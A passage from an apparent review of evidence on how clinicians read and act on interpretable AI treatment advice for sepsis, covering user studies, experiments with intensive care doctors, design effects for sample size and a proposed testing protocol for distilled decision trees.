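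The rule sets varied in length, in how often the same conditions appeared, and in the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that the rules define once and then refer to by name. Each additional concept added about six seconds to response time. Each additional line added about one second, but this effect was significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination each time than when they gave it a name.

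None of these variations significantly changed accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. A nurse on a busy shift may not have that time and could make mistakes instead. Participants were slower and less accurate on questions about a change than on simple predictions, which is a reason to test more than prediction.

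Only 367 of the 900 people entered the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions, so the findings describe people who could already follow such rules fairly well. The findings are also harder to apply in medicine because a lay reader new to "septic shock" would have to look up its definition each time, while an intensive care doctor uses the term daily. The result about named concepts probably carries over to labels the developer has made up, such as "high-risk profile B", but not to established clinical terms.

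### A clear model can hide its mistakes

The largest experiments on simple models were done outside medicine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 lay people in four preregistered experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. All participants saw the same apartments, and on the typical ones all versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

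In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were clearly best at guessing the model's prediction. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. But they did not follow it more closely, even though it was on average more accurate than they were.

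The researchers then showed participants apartments on which the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, half of the participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, those with the clear model again corrected the model less, but the difference was no longer significant among those who did.

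A doctor reading a sepsis tree could make the same mistake by checking that the pressure is below 65 and the fluid above 30 mL/kg, then giving the dose without noticing that the patient has heart failure. The experiments also suggest having the doctor choose a dose before opening the tree and flagging unusual patients on the screen. Neither remedy has been proven for sepsis, and clinicians may be better at noticing an odd patient than lay people are at noticing an odd apartment. The model in the experiments was a linear formula, not a tree, and the findings about mistakes come from three unusual apartments.

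### Preference and performance

People do not always prefer the format that helps them most. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 participants the policy of a simulated self-driving car as a decision tree with three layers of questions, as one of two kinds of text, or as a computer program. The content was the same in every format. Participants predicted the car's next actions before and after seeing the policy, and rated their confidence in each prediction.

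Participants rated the text as significantly more usable than the tree, but those with the tree predicted the car's behaviour better. A hospital that chose a format by staff preference would risk picking the worse one. However, results from a driving simulation may not apply on a ward, and staff may refuse to use a tool they dislike.

Text may still be useful as an addition to the tree. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled a policy into a decision tree, took the path leading to a particular action, and had a language model turn that path into a sentence. In their user study, lay people predicted an agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations and found them as helpful as ones written by a human expert, but they had trouble recognising invented facts in generated explanations. A test of a sepsis tree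 with added sentences should therefore plant some errors in the sentences too.

People who can predict a model's output well may still not make good decisions with its help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They ran two online experiments and a smaller in-person study, asking lay participants about the fat content of meals. In one experiment participants predicted what the AI would decide, and in the other they made the decision themselves with its help. The results of the prediction task did not match those of the decision task, and participants' trust and preferences did not predict how well they performed.

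Despite these results, simulatability still has some value for a sepsis policy, because a clinician who cannot work out what the tree will do can hardly find an error in it or explain it to a colleague. But showing that doctors can predict the tree's recommendations does not establish that they will choose better doses with it.

### Tests with clinicians

In 2020, Hegselmann and colleagues published one of the few tests of whether doctors can read a model correctly. They used a generalised additive model, which calculates a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions from different measurements and can display each contribution as a curve. Twelve clinicians reviewed eight such displays and judged whether statements about them were true. They got 83% of 360 answers right, where guessing would give 50%, and typically said they were certain they had understood. Accuracy depended on how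 complicated the display was. The study shows that doctors can read these curves fairly well, but one wrong answer in six is a lot if they are reviewing a model to decide whether it is safe to use.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of explanation. They recruited 39 clinicians from two American academic health systems, including 21 nurses and 17 physicians, 11 of them still in training. The participants worked with a neural network that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers trained it on 284,302 admissions, with 55 measurements and personal details for each patient.

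An attribution explanation scored each measurement by how much it had raised or lowered the predicted risk. A counterfactual explanation showed changes to some measurements that would bring the prediction below the high-risk threshold, for example a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure. A rule-based explanation listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction high almost regardless of the other measurements, such as a lactate above 1.4 together with a respiratory rate above 20.

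Each participant saw five synthetic patients, all at high risk according to the model. They first picked and ranked the five measurements they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw the three explanations one at a time in random order, and could change their ranking after each. They also rated on a scale from −2 to +2 whether the explanation had increased their trust in the model, whether it had increased their understanding of the model, and whether they understood the explanation itself. The table gives the average ratings and the average number of ranking changes, which the researchers used to measure influence.

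| Outcome | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increase in understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understanding of the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ranking changes per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution came first on all four outcomes, and its lead over both alternatives remained significant after adjusting for the patient, the order of the explanations and the participants' characteristics. But the differences were small, with adjusted gaps of 0.17 to 0.23 points on the three rating scales. When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end, attribution was significantly ahead only on how much they felt it had influenced them.

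Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 before the session to 1.89 after it, while nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses need explanations less because they follow protocols more often. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together. Most preferred short versions, including 32 of the 38 who answered the question about rules. In free comments, 15 of 24 people were positive about attribution, compared with 5 of 25 for rules and 4 of 23 for counterfactuals.

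Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise attribution. The study supports this as far as clinicians' preferences go, but two features of its design favoured attribution. The attribution charts displayed the five highest-scoring measurements plus any that appeared in the other two explanations, so they generally contained more information. Also, to assess influence, the study had participants rank measurements by importance, which is exactly what an attribution chart does. There was no correct ranking to compare theirs with, so more influence may have meant better or worse judgement.

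The study included no cases in which participants had to recognise a false alarm, and it had no comparison group that worked without explanations. An explanation that made clinicians trust a wrong prediction would have scored well on the trust scale. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may not match objective measures. In work on sepsis advice, clinicians' ratings of usefulness did not predict what they did.

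The low score for rules also doesn't show how clinicians would rate distilled trees. Each rule in this study was built afterwards to describe a neural network's prediction for one patient. A different patient would have had a different rule, so participants could never learn the model as a whole. A distilled tree is the same for every patient and makes the recommendation itself. No study described here has tested such a tree against an attribution chart with intensive care clinicians.

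### Scores without human subjects

Experiments with clinicians are slow and expensive, so an automatic score would be valuable if it gave the same answers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning By Distilling Policies Into Programs* (2025) distils neural network policies into small programs, including decision trees, and scores the programs by their running time and memory use. The paper reports that these scores lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies.

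The human experiments above give some reason to doubt that a model's size or computation can measure its interpretability. The students in Bastani and colleagues' study did better with the larger of two models, so a score based on size would have ranked them wrongly. Giving a repeated condition a name can shorten a set of rules, yet Lage and colleagues' participants took longer to read rules with named conditions. Tambwekar and Gombolay presented one policy as a tree, as text and as a program, and people could predict the car's behavior better from the tree. A measure of how much computation the policy needs could not have detected this difference, because the policy was the same in all three.

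Automatic scores are likely to be more reliable when the policies being compared share a format. A developer can tell without an experiment that a sepsis tree with 8 leaves is quicker to read than one with 80. Developers could use the scores to reduce a hundred candidate trees to three or four, then test those with clinicians. But the scores don't reflect whether a threshold looks familiar or whether a measurement is available at night.

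### A protocol for testing a sepsis tree

A sound test needs at least three groups of clinicians, all choosing doses for patients described in writing. The first group uses the distilled tree, the second sees the teacher's recommendation with an explanation such as an attribution chart, and the third has no AI. The first group could do better than the third simply because any good advice helps. Comparing the first group with the second shows whether the tree itself adds anything. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing explanations with ones that people have written. A senior doctor's one-sentence reason for the same dose would be a demanding fourth condition.

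In this comparison, the tree and the teacher should recommend the same dose for every patient, as the apartment models did on typical cases. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from the advice rather than its presentation. Patients for whom the tree and the teacher disagree need a separate analysis.

The test should include some patients for whom the teacher is wrong and the tree has copied the mistake. Sepsis rarely has a single correct dose, so a panel that has not seen the AI's advice should identify the options it considers clearly unsafe, such as no treatment for a patient in severe shock. Unsafe recommendations have to be more common in the test than in practice, or each clinician would see very few, and the researcher then has to correct the overall score for the difference. If clinicians respond well to 90% of the sound recommendations and 50% of the unsafe ones,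 their overall score is 80% in a test where a quarter of the recommendations are unsafe, but it would be 88% if only 5% were. The researcher should report the rates for sound and unsafe recommendations separately, because the second rate is the one that concerns safety. Measures of appropriate reliance build on the same distinction.

A computer should assign clinicians to groups at random and shuffle the patients for each clinician, because order affects responses. Brown and colleagues found that participants changed their rankings less for explanations that came later. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. This kept the model's mistakes on those apartments from affecting earlier answers, but a clinician on a ward may see an error first. Shuffling lets the researcher measure how an early error changes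 the response to later advice.

Clinicians who have seen the tree may keep using it when they are meant to work without it. In a pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who had seen a model's simple two-feature formula began to use it themselves, so their first estimates for new apartments moved towards the model's prediction before they saw it. A three-question sepsis tree is just as easy to remember. A study needs fewer participants if every clinician works both with and without the tree, but they should then dose all the patients without AI first. Otherwise, the researcher should use separate groups.

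The groups should contain similar proportions of nurses, trainees and senior doctors. A junior doctor may follow a wrong recommendation that a consultant would reject, and an average over both would hide this. The researcher should also preregister the study, which means publishing the main outcome, the rules for excluding participants and the planned analysis before collecting data. With four tasks and several measures for each, at least one result will probably look favourable by chance. Excluding everyone who fails the practice questions will also make the tree seem easier to use than it is.

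### How many clinicians?

Suppose 20 clinicians judge 16 patients each. This produces 320 answers, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, because a cautious doctor is cautious with every patient. If the correlation between two answers from the same clinician is 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of answers by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.5

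Here m is the number of answers per clinician and ρ is the correlation. The 320 answers therefore carry about as much information as 320 / 2.5 = 128 independent ones. If 70% are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 320 answers were treated as independent.

Adding clinicians helps more than adding patients. If the same 20 clinicians judged 32 patients each, their 640 answers would be worth about 156 independent ones. If 40 clinicians judged 16 patients each, the 640 answers would be worth 256. The 20 clinicians' answers could never be worth more than 20 / 0.1 = 200 independent ones, however many patients they judged.

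Correcting for repeated answers from the same person can widen the uncertainty of a published result. Hegselmann et al. reported their 83% result with an uncertainty of 2 points, which is what the usual formula gives for 360 independent answers. But those answers came from 12 people, and if answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the uncertainty would be about 4 points. Brown et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. accounted for repeated answers with mixed-effects models, which estimate a separate baseline for each participant.

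Clinicians' answers about the same patient are also correlated, because a case that is hard for one clinician tends to be hard for others. A study with hundreds of clinicians but only two unsafe recommendations could precisely measure how clinicians respond to those two and still reveal little about how they respond to other errors.

Detection of unsafe advice is the hardest outcome to study because only the unsafe recommendations provide data on it. If clinicians given the teacher's advice and an explanation reject 50% of unsafe recommendations, a study needs about 91 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70% with the tree, at the usual 5% significance level. If answers for all 16 patients counted, 15 clinicians per group would be enough. If only four of the 16 recommendations are unsafe, each group needs 30 clinicians, because each clinician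 supplies only four relevant answers, even though the design effect falls to 1.3. Three groups would need 90 clinicians, more than twice as many as took part in Brown and colleagues' study, which they describe as one of the largest of its kind with clinicians.

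## What did intensive care clinicians do when shown AI treatment advice?

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatment for four patients, including Ruth Silva, first without AI and then with advice from the researchers' copy of the AI Clinician. Researchers at Imperial College London later ran two larger experiments on the same kind of decision. Nobody knows the correct dose, so the researchers could not score clinicians against it in any of the three experiments.

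### Four patients and four displays

The 24 participants worked for one large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were attending physicians (the most senior grade), six were advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners), and three were fellows in training. In video sessions of 20 to 50 minutes, they thought aloud as they looked through each patient's record. They then chose whether to start or increase each drug, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

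The patients came in random order, but everyone saw the displays in the same order. Participants treated the first patient without AI. The second came with a line of text giving the AI's recommended doses. The third came with the text and the chart of five influential measurements described earlier. The fourth came with a bar chart that ranked five possible treatments by the model's estimate of their value, with colours showing how often past clinicians had chosen each one. Sivaraman and colleagues called the system "Sepsis-AI" in case participants had heard about the dispute over the AI Clinician.

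Participants liked the explanations, but their decisions barely changed. On seven-point scales, they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with text alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. Their choices for both drugs matched the AI's about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% without AI. That is a difference of about two in the 24 decisions made with each display.

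Even the 42% overstates how often participants followed advice they would not have thought of themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues picked moments when the AI departed from what past clinicians most often did, but for two of the four patients it recommended the same changes that most attendings in the study chose without it. About 30 of the 72 decisions participants made with AI matched its advice in full. Only six of those 30 differed from the attendings' majority choice, and all six must have concerned Ruth Silva or a 39-year-old woman with diabetes, the two patients for whom the AI and the attendings disagreed. Participants made roughly 36 decisions about these two with AI, so they fully accepted the unusual advice about one time in six.

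Agreement with the attendings' majority fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it. The advice may have moved some participants away from the usual choice, but not all the way to the AI's. However, the attendings who defined the majority were also among the participants working without AI, which inflates the 63%. None of these differences in decisions was statistically significant.

All participants saw the displays in the same order, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. They had already used the AI once before they saw the first chart, so a higher rating could reflect either the explanation or growing familiarity. They also found the cases about one point harder with the ranked treatments than without AI, perhaps because the chart gave them more to think about or because they were tired. The researchers fixed the order so that participants could get used to the interface gradually,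 but varying it between participants would have separated the effects of the displays from those of familiarity and tiredness.

### Ignore, negotiate, consider, rely

The recordings are more informative than the percentages. Two researchers coded 12.6 hours of them and found four patterns of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | Never let the advice change a decision |
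| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected, altered or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | Followed a recommendation completely or not at all |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Clinicians who ignored the advice usually had a firm plan before they read it. The advice still reassured some of them and made others doubt themselves. One said it made them think harder about starting a vasopressor, but they gave fluid as planned. Clinicians in the "consider" group deferred to the AI in three of their nine decisions, mostly when they were unsure.

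Seniority did not explain the differences. Five of the seven clinicians who ignored the AI were attendings, as were both who relied on it. But each clinician made only three AI-assisted decisions, so some might have ended up in another group if they had seen different patients.

Half of the participants negotiated with the AI's advice. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they accepted the advice on fluid or the vasopressor but not both. In 12, they discussed the recommended amount and usually rejected it. The AI Clinician's middle level for fluid was 75 mL over four hours, which one physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Others agreed with both parts of the advice but wanted to give the fluid first and wait an hour or two before starting the vasopressor. They were more willing to try an unexpected recommendation if the patient seemed stable.

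The charts moved some participants toward the AI's advice and others away from it. One physician had wanted to restart a vasopressor but gave fluid instead, partly because the chart showed that few past clinicians had restarted one. Several participants feared that showing novices what other doctors had done would teach them common mistakes. Another participant rejected a recommendation because the chart listed a low blood urea nitrogen and they could not see why that would favour fluid over a vasopressor.

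Much of the disagreement was about information the AI did not have. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would next examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. A distilled tree could use the result of a leg raise, but only if the hospital records contain it.

In a small pilot study in London, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (*Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, 2024) found similar behaviour among nurses and doctors. They showed participants one real patient at three points in time, along with the AI Clinician's doses. A junior nurse partly agreed with the vasopressor dose but rejected the fluid, because the patient was producing little urine and might become overloaded. A senior nurse could not understand why the AI kept a small dose of vasopressor going after the blood pressure had reached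 its target. A newly qualified doctor would follow the AI at night only if its advice matched their own judgement, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion.

Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four behaviours to appropriate reliance, because clinicians who negotiated saw several reasonable options and overrode the AI for specific reasons. That is plausible, but the study could not show whether they accepted the right parts of the AI's advice.

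### Half a recommendation is a different treatment

The AI Clinician estimates how a patient will do on a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses. A clinician who accepts only one of the two recommended doses gives a combination that neither the AI nor the clinician had proposed.

Ruth Silva's case shows how this happens. The AI recommended raising the vasopressor and leaving the fluid unchanged, while most attendings wanted to do the opposite. The table gives invented values for her four options on the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100.

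| | Vasopressor unchanged | Vasopressor raised |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid unchanged | 20 | 55 |
| Fluid increased | 50 | 35 |

The AI's choice is worth 55 and the attendings' choice 50. Accepting the vasopressor but also giving the fluid is worth 35, which is worse than either. With other numbers, this compromise could be the best option. A participant in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues made this kind of compromise for one patient, deciding to start a vasopressor as advised, then noticing that the patient had received no fluid and adding some.

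The problem grows with each decision. Even if a clinician accepts both doses, the model's estimate assumes that clinicians will also follow the policy at every later step. A clinician who can accept both doses, only one of them, or neither has four ways to respond to each recommendation. Over the AI Clinician's maximum of 18 steps, there are 4¹⁸, or almost 69 billion, possible sequences of responses. Off-policy evaluation of the original policy does not estimate how patients would do under the mix of accepted and rejected doses that clinicians actually produce.

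Delays are easy to miss in data recorded in four-hour steps. If a doctor gives fluid at noon and starts the vasopressor at two o'clock, the record shows both in the same interval. This would count as full acceptance of advice to give both, although the patient spent two hours on fluid alone.

A developer can at least evaluate the most likely compromises in advance. Suppose clinicians follow a tree's vasopressor dose, v*, but choose the fluid themselves. If they chose fluid as past clinicians did for patients in the same state and on the same vasopressor dose, the fluid terms would cancel out of the importance weight described earlier. Each step would then multiply the weight by

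1 / π_b(v* | s) if the recorded vasopressor dose was v*, and by 0 otherwise.

Here π_b(v* | s) is the probability that past clinicians gave that vasopressor dose in state *s*. More patients would contribute to the estimate because only one drug has to match. If the vasopressor matches in 90% of steps and both drugs match in 80%, about 35% of ten-step histories keep some weight, compared with 11% when both drugs have to match, assuming matches are independent across steps. The assumption about fluid is the weak point, because clinicians might choose fluid doses differently after seeing the AI's advice.

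### Advice changed doses, but explanations added little

The 24 clinicians chose only whether to raise or lower each drug. In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors for exact doses for the next hour. The doctors had a median of 11 years of clinical experience. Each worked through 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four of them for practice. The other 12 were divided among four conditions:

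- the patient's data alone
- the data and the range of doses that past clinicians had given to patients in the same state
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and the five measurements that best explained why the model had put the patient in that state.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could separate the advice's effect on doses from the effect of the case. They also varied the order, which the American study had not done for its displays.

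The table shows the average difference from the doses that doctors chose with the patient's data alone.

| Information added | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Past clinicians' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant for the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not for past clinicians' doses. A difference of 90 mL per hour adds up to 360 mL of fluid over four hours, which is enough to matter. These figures include both increases and decreases, so they don't measure how far doctors moved towards the AI's dose. They also don't measure whether patients would have done better.

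Adding the explanation did not increase the effect. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to it, or that the doctors may have settled on a quick way of dealing with repeated cases and stopped reading the explanations. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Like the chart in the American study, the explanation covered only how the model grouped patients.

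Doses varied less between doctors when the recommended dose was lower than what unaided doctors gave, and more when it was higher. The AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians give, so it might make fluid doses on a ward more uniform and vasopressor doses more varied.

Doctors' enthusiasm for AI and years of experience barely predicted how close their doses were to the AI's. The only nominally significant correlation was between experience and vasopressor doses (r = −0.086, p = 0.047). It explains less than 1% of the variation, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests.

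The doctors rated the explanations poorly, averaging 2.22 (trainees) and 1.97 (senior doctors) on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed advice that came with an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. A doctor's rating cannot replace a measurement of what the doctor prescribes, but the lack of correlation doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. A good explanation should make a doctor follow sound advice more closely and unsound advice less closely. A doctor who benefited in both ways could honestly rate the explanation highly and show no overall change in adherence.

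### Dangerous advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) made up bad advice to test whether doctors would catch it. They brought 38 intensive care doctors into a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed both drugs for the next hour. A large screen then displayed an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

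Four of the six recommendations were safe, always including the first. The two unsafe ones advised extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The doctors believed that the advice came from a real AI that researchers had validated on past records but not yet on live patients.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the advice. Including them is reasonable because they would probably have avoided the harm, but it means the 92% isn't comparable with the 29%, which leaves out doctors who only asked for help. Doctors asked for help in 36% of the safe trials, so the comparable figure for safe advice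 is between 36% and 65%.

The doctors let about 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations through, and asked for help with about seven of those. This is encouraging for such obvious errors, but the doctors still let roughly six dangerous recommendations through without asking for help. The researchers acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. Doctors would presumably catch less extreme errors less often.

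Rejecting safe advice also has drawbacks. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe, and doctors respond as they did in the simulation. They would stop about 42 of the unsafe recommendations and 276 of the safe ones, so 87% of the advice they stopped would be safe. Not all of those 276 decisions would be mistakes, because "safe" in this study meant only that a dose was not extreme, and a doctor could have had good reasons to prefer a different dose.

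Doctors could also object to a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose),

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. The measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. For example, a doctor who starts at 0.20 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute and moves a fifth of the way towards a safe recommendation of 0.25 ends up at 0.21. The same fractional move towards an unsafe 0.60 gives 0.28. In the experiment, vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for help, which would limit the danger if a senior colleague were available. At night, one might not be.

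Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). After each doctor judged one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommended treatment to accepting it. Two is too few to estimate how often this would happen, but on a real ward the pressure might come from a consultant instead of a nurse.

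### What the doctors looked at

The doctors in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that the doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios, 37% more than the 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself.

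The explanations received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that they had too few participants to detect a difference. The experiment therefore neither clearly showed nor ruled out that doctors look more at explanations when advice seems dangerous. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice, perhaps because the doses were so extreme that they saw no need to check.

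They would have learned little from the explanations anyway. For each patient, the researchers displayed the same four explanations with the safe and the unsafe recommendation:

- a sentence comparing the estimated value of the recommended dose with the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important measurements
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

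A doctor who read all four closely could not have found a flaw specific to the unsafe dose. With a distilled tree, an extreme dose would come with its own path, but this experiment doesn't establish whether doctors would read it.

Every doctor saw the explanations, so the study cannot show whether doctors would have stopped more or fewer unsafe recommendations without explanations.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the past cases averaged only 1.4. Their ratings for each kind of explanation did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. As in the 2023 experiment, self-reports did not predict behaviour. Gaze is an imperfect measure of use, though, because a doctor can take in a simple chart at a glance and spend much longer on a useless paragraph.

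### Judging decisions when no dose is known to be right

Each of these designs deals differently with the lack of a known correct answer. Sivaraman and colleagues compared decisions with the AI's advice, the original clinician's treatment and the majority choice of the attendings. None of these is necessarily correct, so moving away from the majority could be an improvement or a mistake. Their design is valuable mainly because participants explained their reasons. For example, a clinician accepted a recommendation but planned to carry it out two hours later, which the doses alone would not have shown. However, thinking aloud may have made participants more deliberate than they would be on a shift.

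The 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues is the best of the three for measuring how much advice changes a prescription, because it has doses from different doctors for the same patients. But a policy that improved every dose could produce the same average change as one that worsened every dose. The simulation can identify some decisions as bad, because the researchers planted the errors. A pilot with other intensive care doctors found 93% agreement with the researchers' classification of the advice as safe or unsafe. This method works only at the extremes, where doctors largely agree, so it cannot test an unusual dose that might be better than usual care, which is the kind of advice that makes sepsis policies interesting.

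More hospital data may not solve this. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, tested whether knowing which treatments sepsis patients received helps a model predict how the severity of their illness will change. In preliminary results, it did not significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that clinicians' treatment may vary too little for its effects to show in the records. It is also possible that moderate differences in dose have little effect on most patients. If so, whether clinicians stop the rare dangerous recommendation would matter more than whether they adjust a recommendation by 100 mL of fluid.

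### Nobody appears to have run this test with a distilled tree

None of these experiments gave clinicians a distilled policy. The American study and the 2023 experiment used versions of the AI Clinician, and the advice in the simulation did not come from a model. Three searches of the arXiv preprint server and one of PubMed, an index of medical papers, found no experiment in which clinicians made treatment decisions with a tree distilled from an AI policy. A broader search might find one, particularly if it used other terms.

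In the nearest examples, clinicians judged a model without treating patients with it. In *Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm* (2013), two physicians compared a machine-learned tree of diabetes treatments with the clinical guideline. They found the tree easy to read, although one was confused at first, and confirmed that it contained all the guideline's treatment recommendations. This comparison is useful for finding missing or incorrect branches, but it does not show whether a doctor would prescribe better with the tree.

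Other researchers asked clinicians for ratings or preferences. The five clinicians in the POETREE study by Pace and colleagues rated the full method 8.3 out of 10 for interpretability, but gave only 5.0 to a version in which a neural network summarised the patient's history for the tree. In *Explaining by Imitating* (2023), seven of nine clinicians from four countries preferred to have a doctor's decisions described by the boundaries at which the doctor switches from one action to another, rather than by the goals the doctor seems to pursue. This slightly favours trees, whose thresholds are such boundaries, but preferences are weak evidence because ratings predicted little of clinicians' behaviour in the sepsis experiments.

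Clinicians had more influence on the hypotension policy by Zhang and colleagues, a simple policy with 19 decision regions. Their feedback led the researchers to add measurements and to concentrate on patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg. These changes helped raise the policy's estimated advantage over current practice from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37 in the final one, on the study's own reward scale. Both figures are off-policy estimates and don't show how clinicians would use the policy at the bedside.

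Papers on new methods often describe their output as suitable for clinicians on the basis of past records. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, for instance, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) evaluated what they call interpretable recommendations on two hospital databases.

A direct test could build on the code that Sivaraman and colleagues published for their copy of the AI Clinician and for the interface their participants used. Another group could distil a tree from that model and give it to clinicians treating the same four patients, this time with the displays in random order.

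## Do explanations improve clinical decisions?

Nobody knows the right dose for a patient with sepsis, so the intensive care experiments could not show whether explanations led doctors to better treatment. Diagnosis is easier to score. A biopsy shows whether a mole was a melanoma, so researchers can count how often doctors were right with and without an explanation. Most of the evidence on whether explanations help therefore comes from clinicians reading medical images, and applying it to drug doses requires some inference.

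### Explained advice against the same advice alone

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare the same advice with and without it. Comparing explained advice with no AI measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, and good advice improves decisions even if nobody reads the explanation.

An AI's advice can have a large effect even without explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers used ultrasound images to estimate how far pregnancies had progressed. Seeing an AI's predictions alone reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Researchers who compared only explained predictions with unaided estimates would have attributed that improvement to the explanations.

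*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of the evidence, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found a negative effect. But the baseline in these studies could be either AI without explanations or no AI, so not all 23 positive results show that an explanation helped.

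In one of the positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and then with predictions and a map of the pixels that had influenced those predictions. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively. Ud Din and colleagues cite the whole six-point rise as a positive effect, although the explanation added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

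The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. Only one of the stronger studies tested predictions with explanations in real time on patients. Its 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing the AI's predictions with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model.

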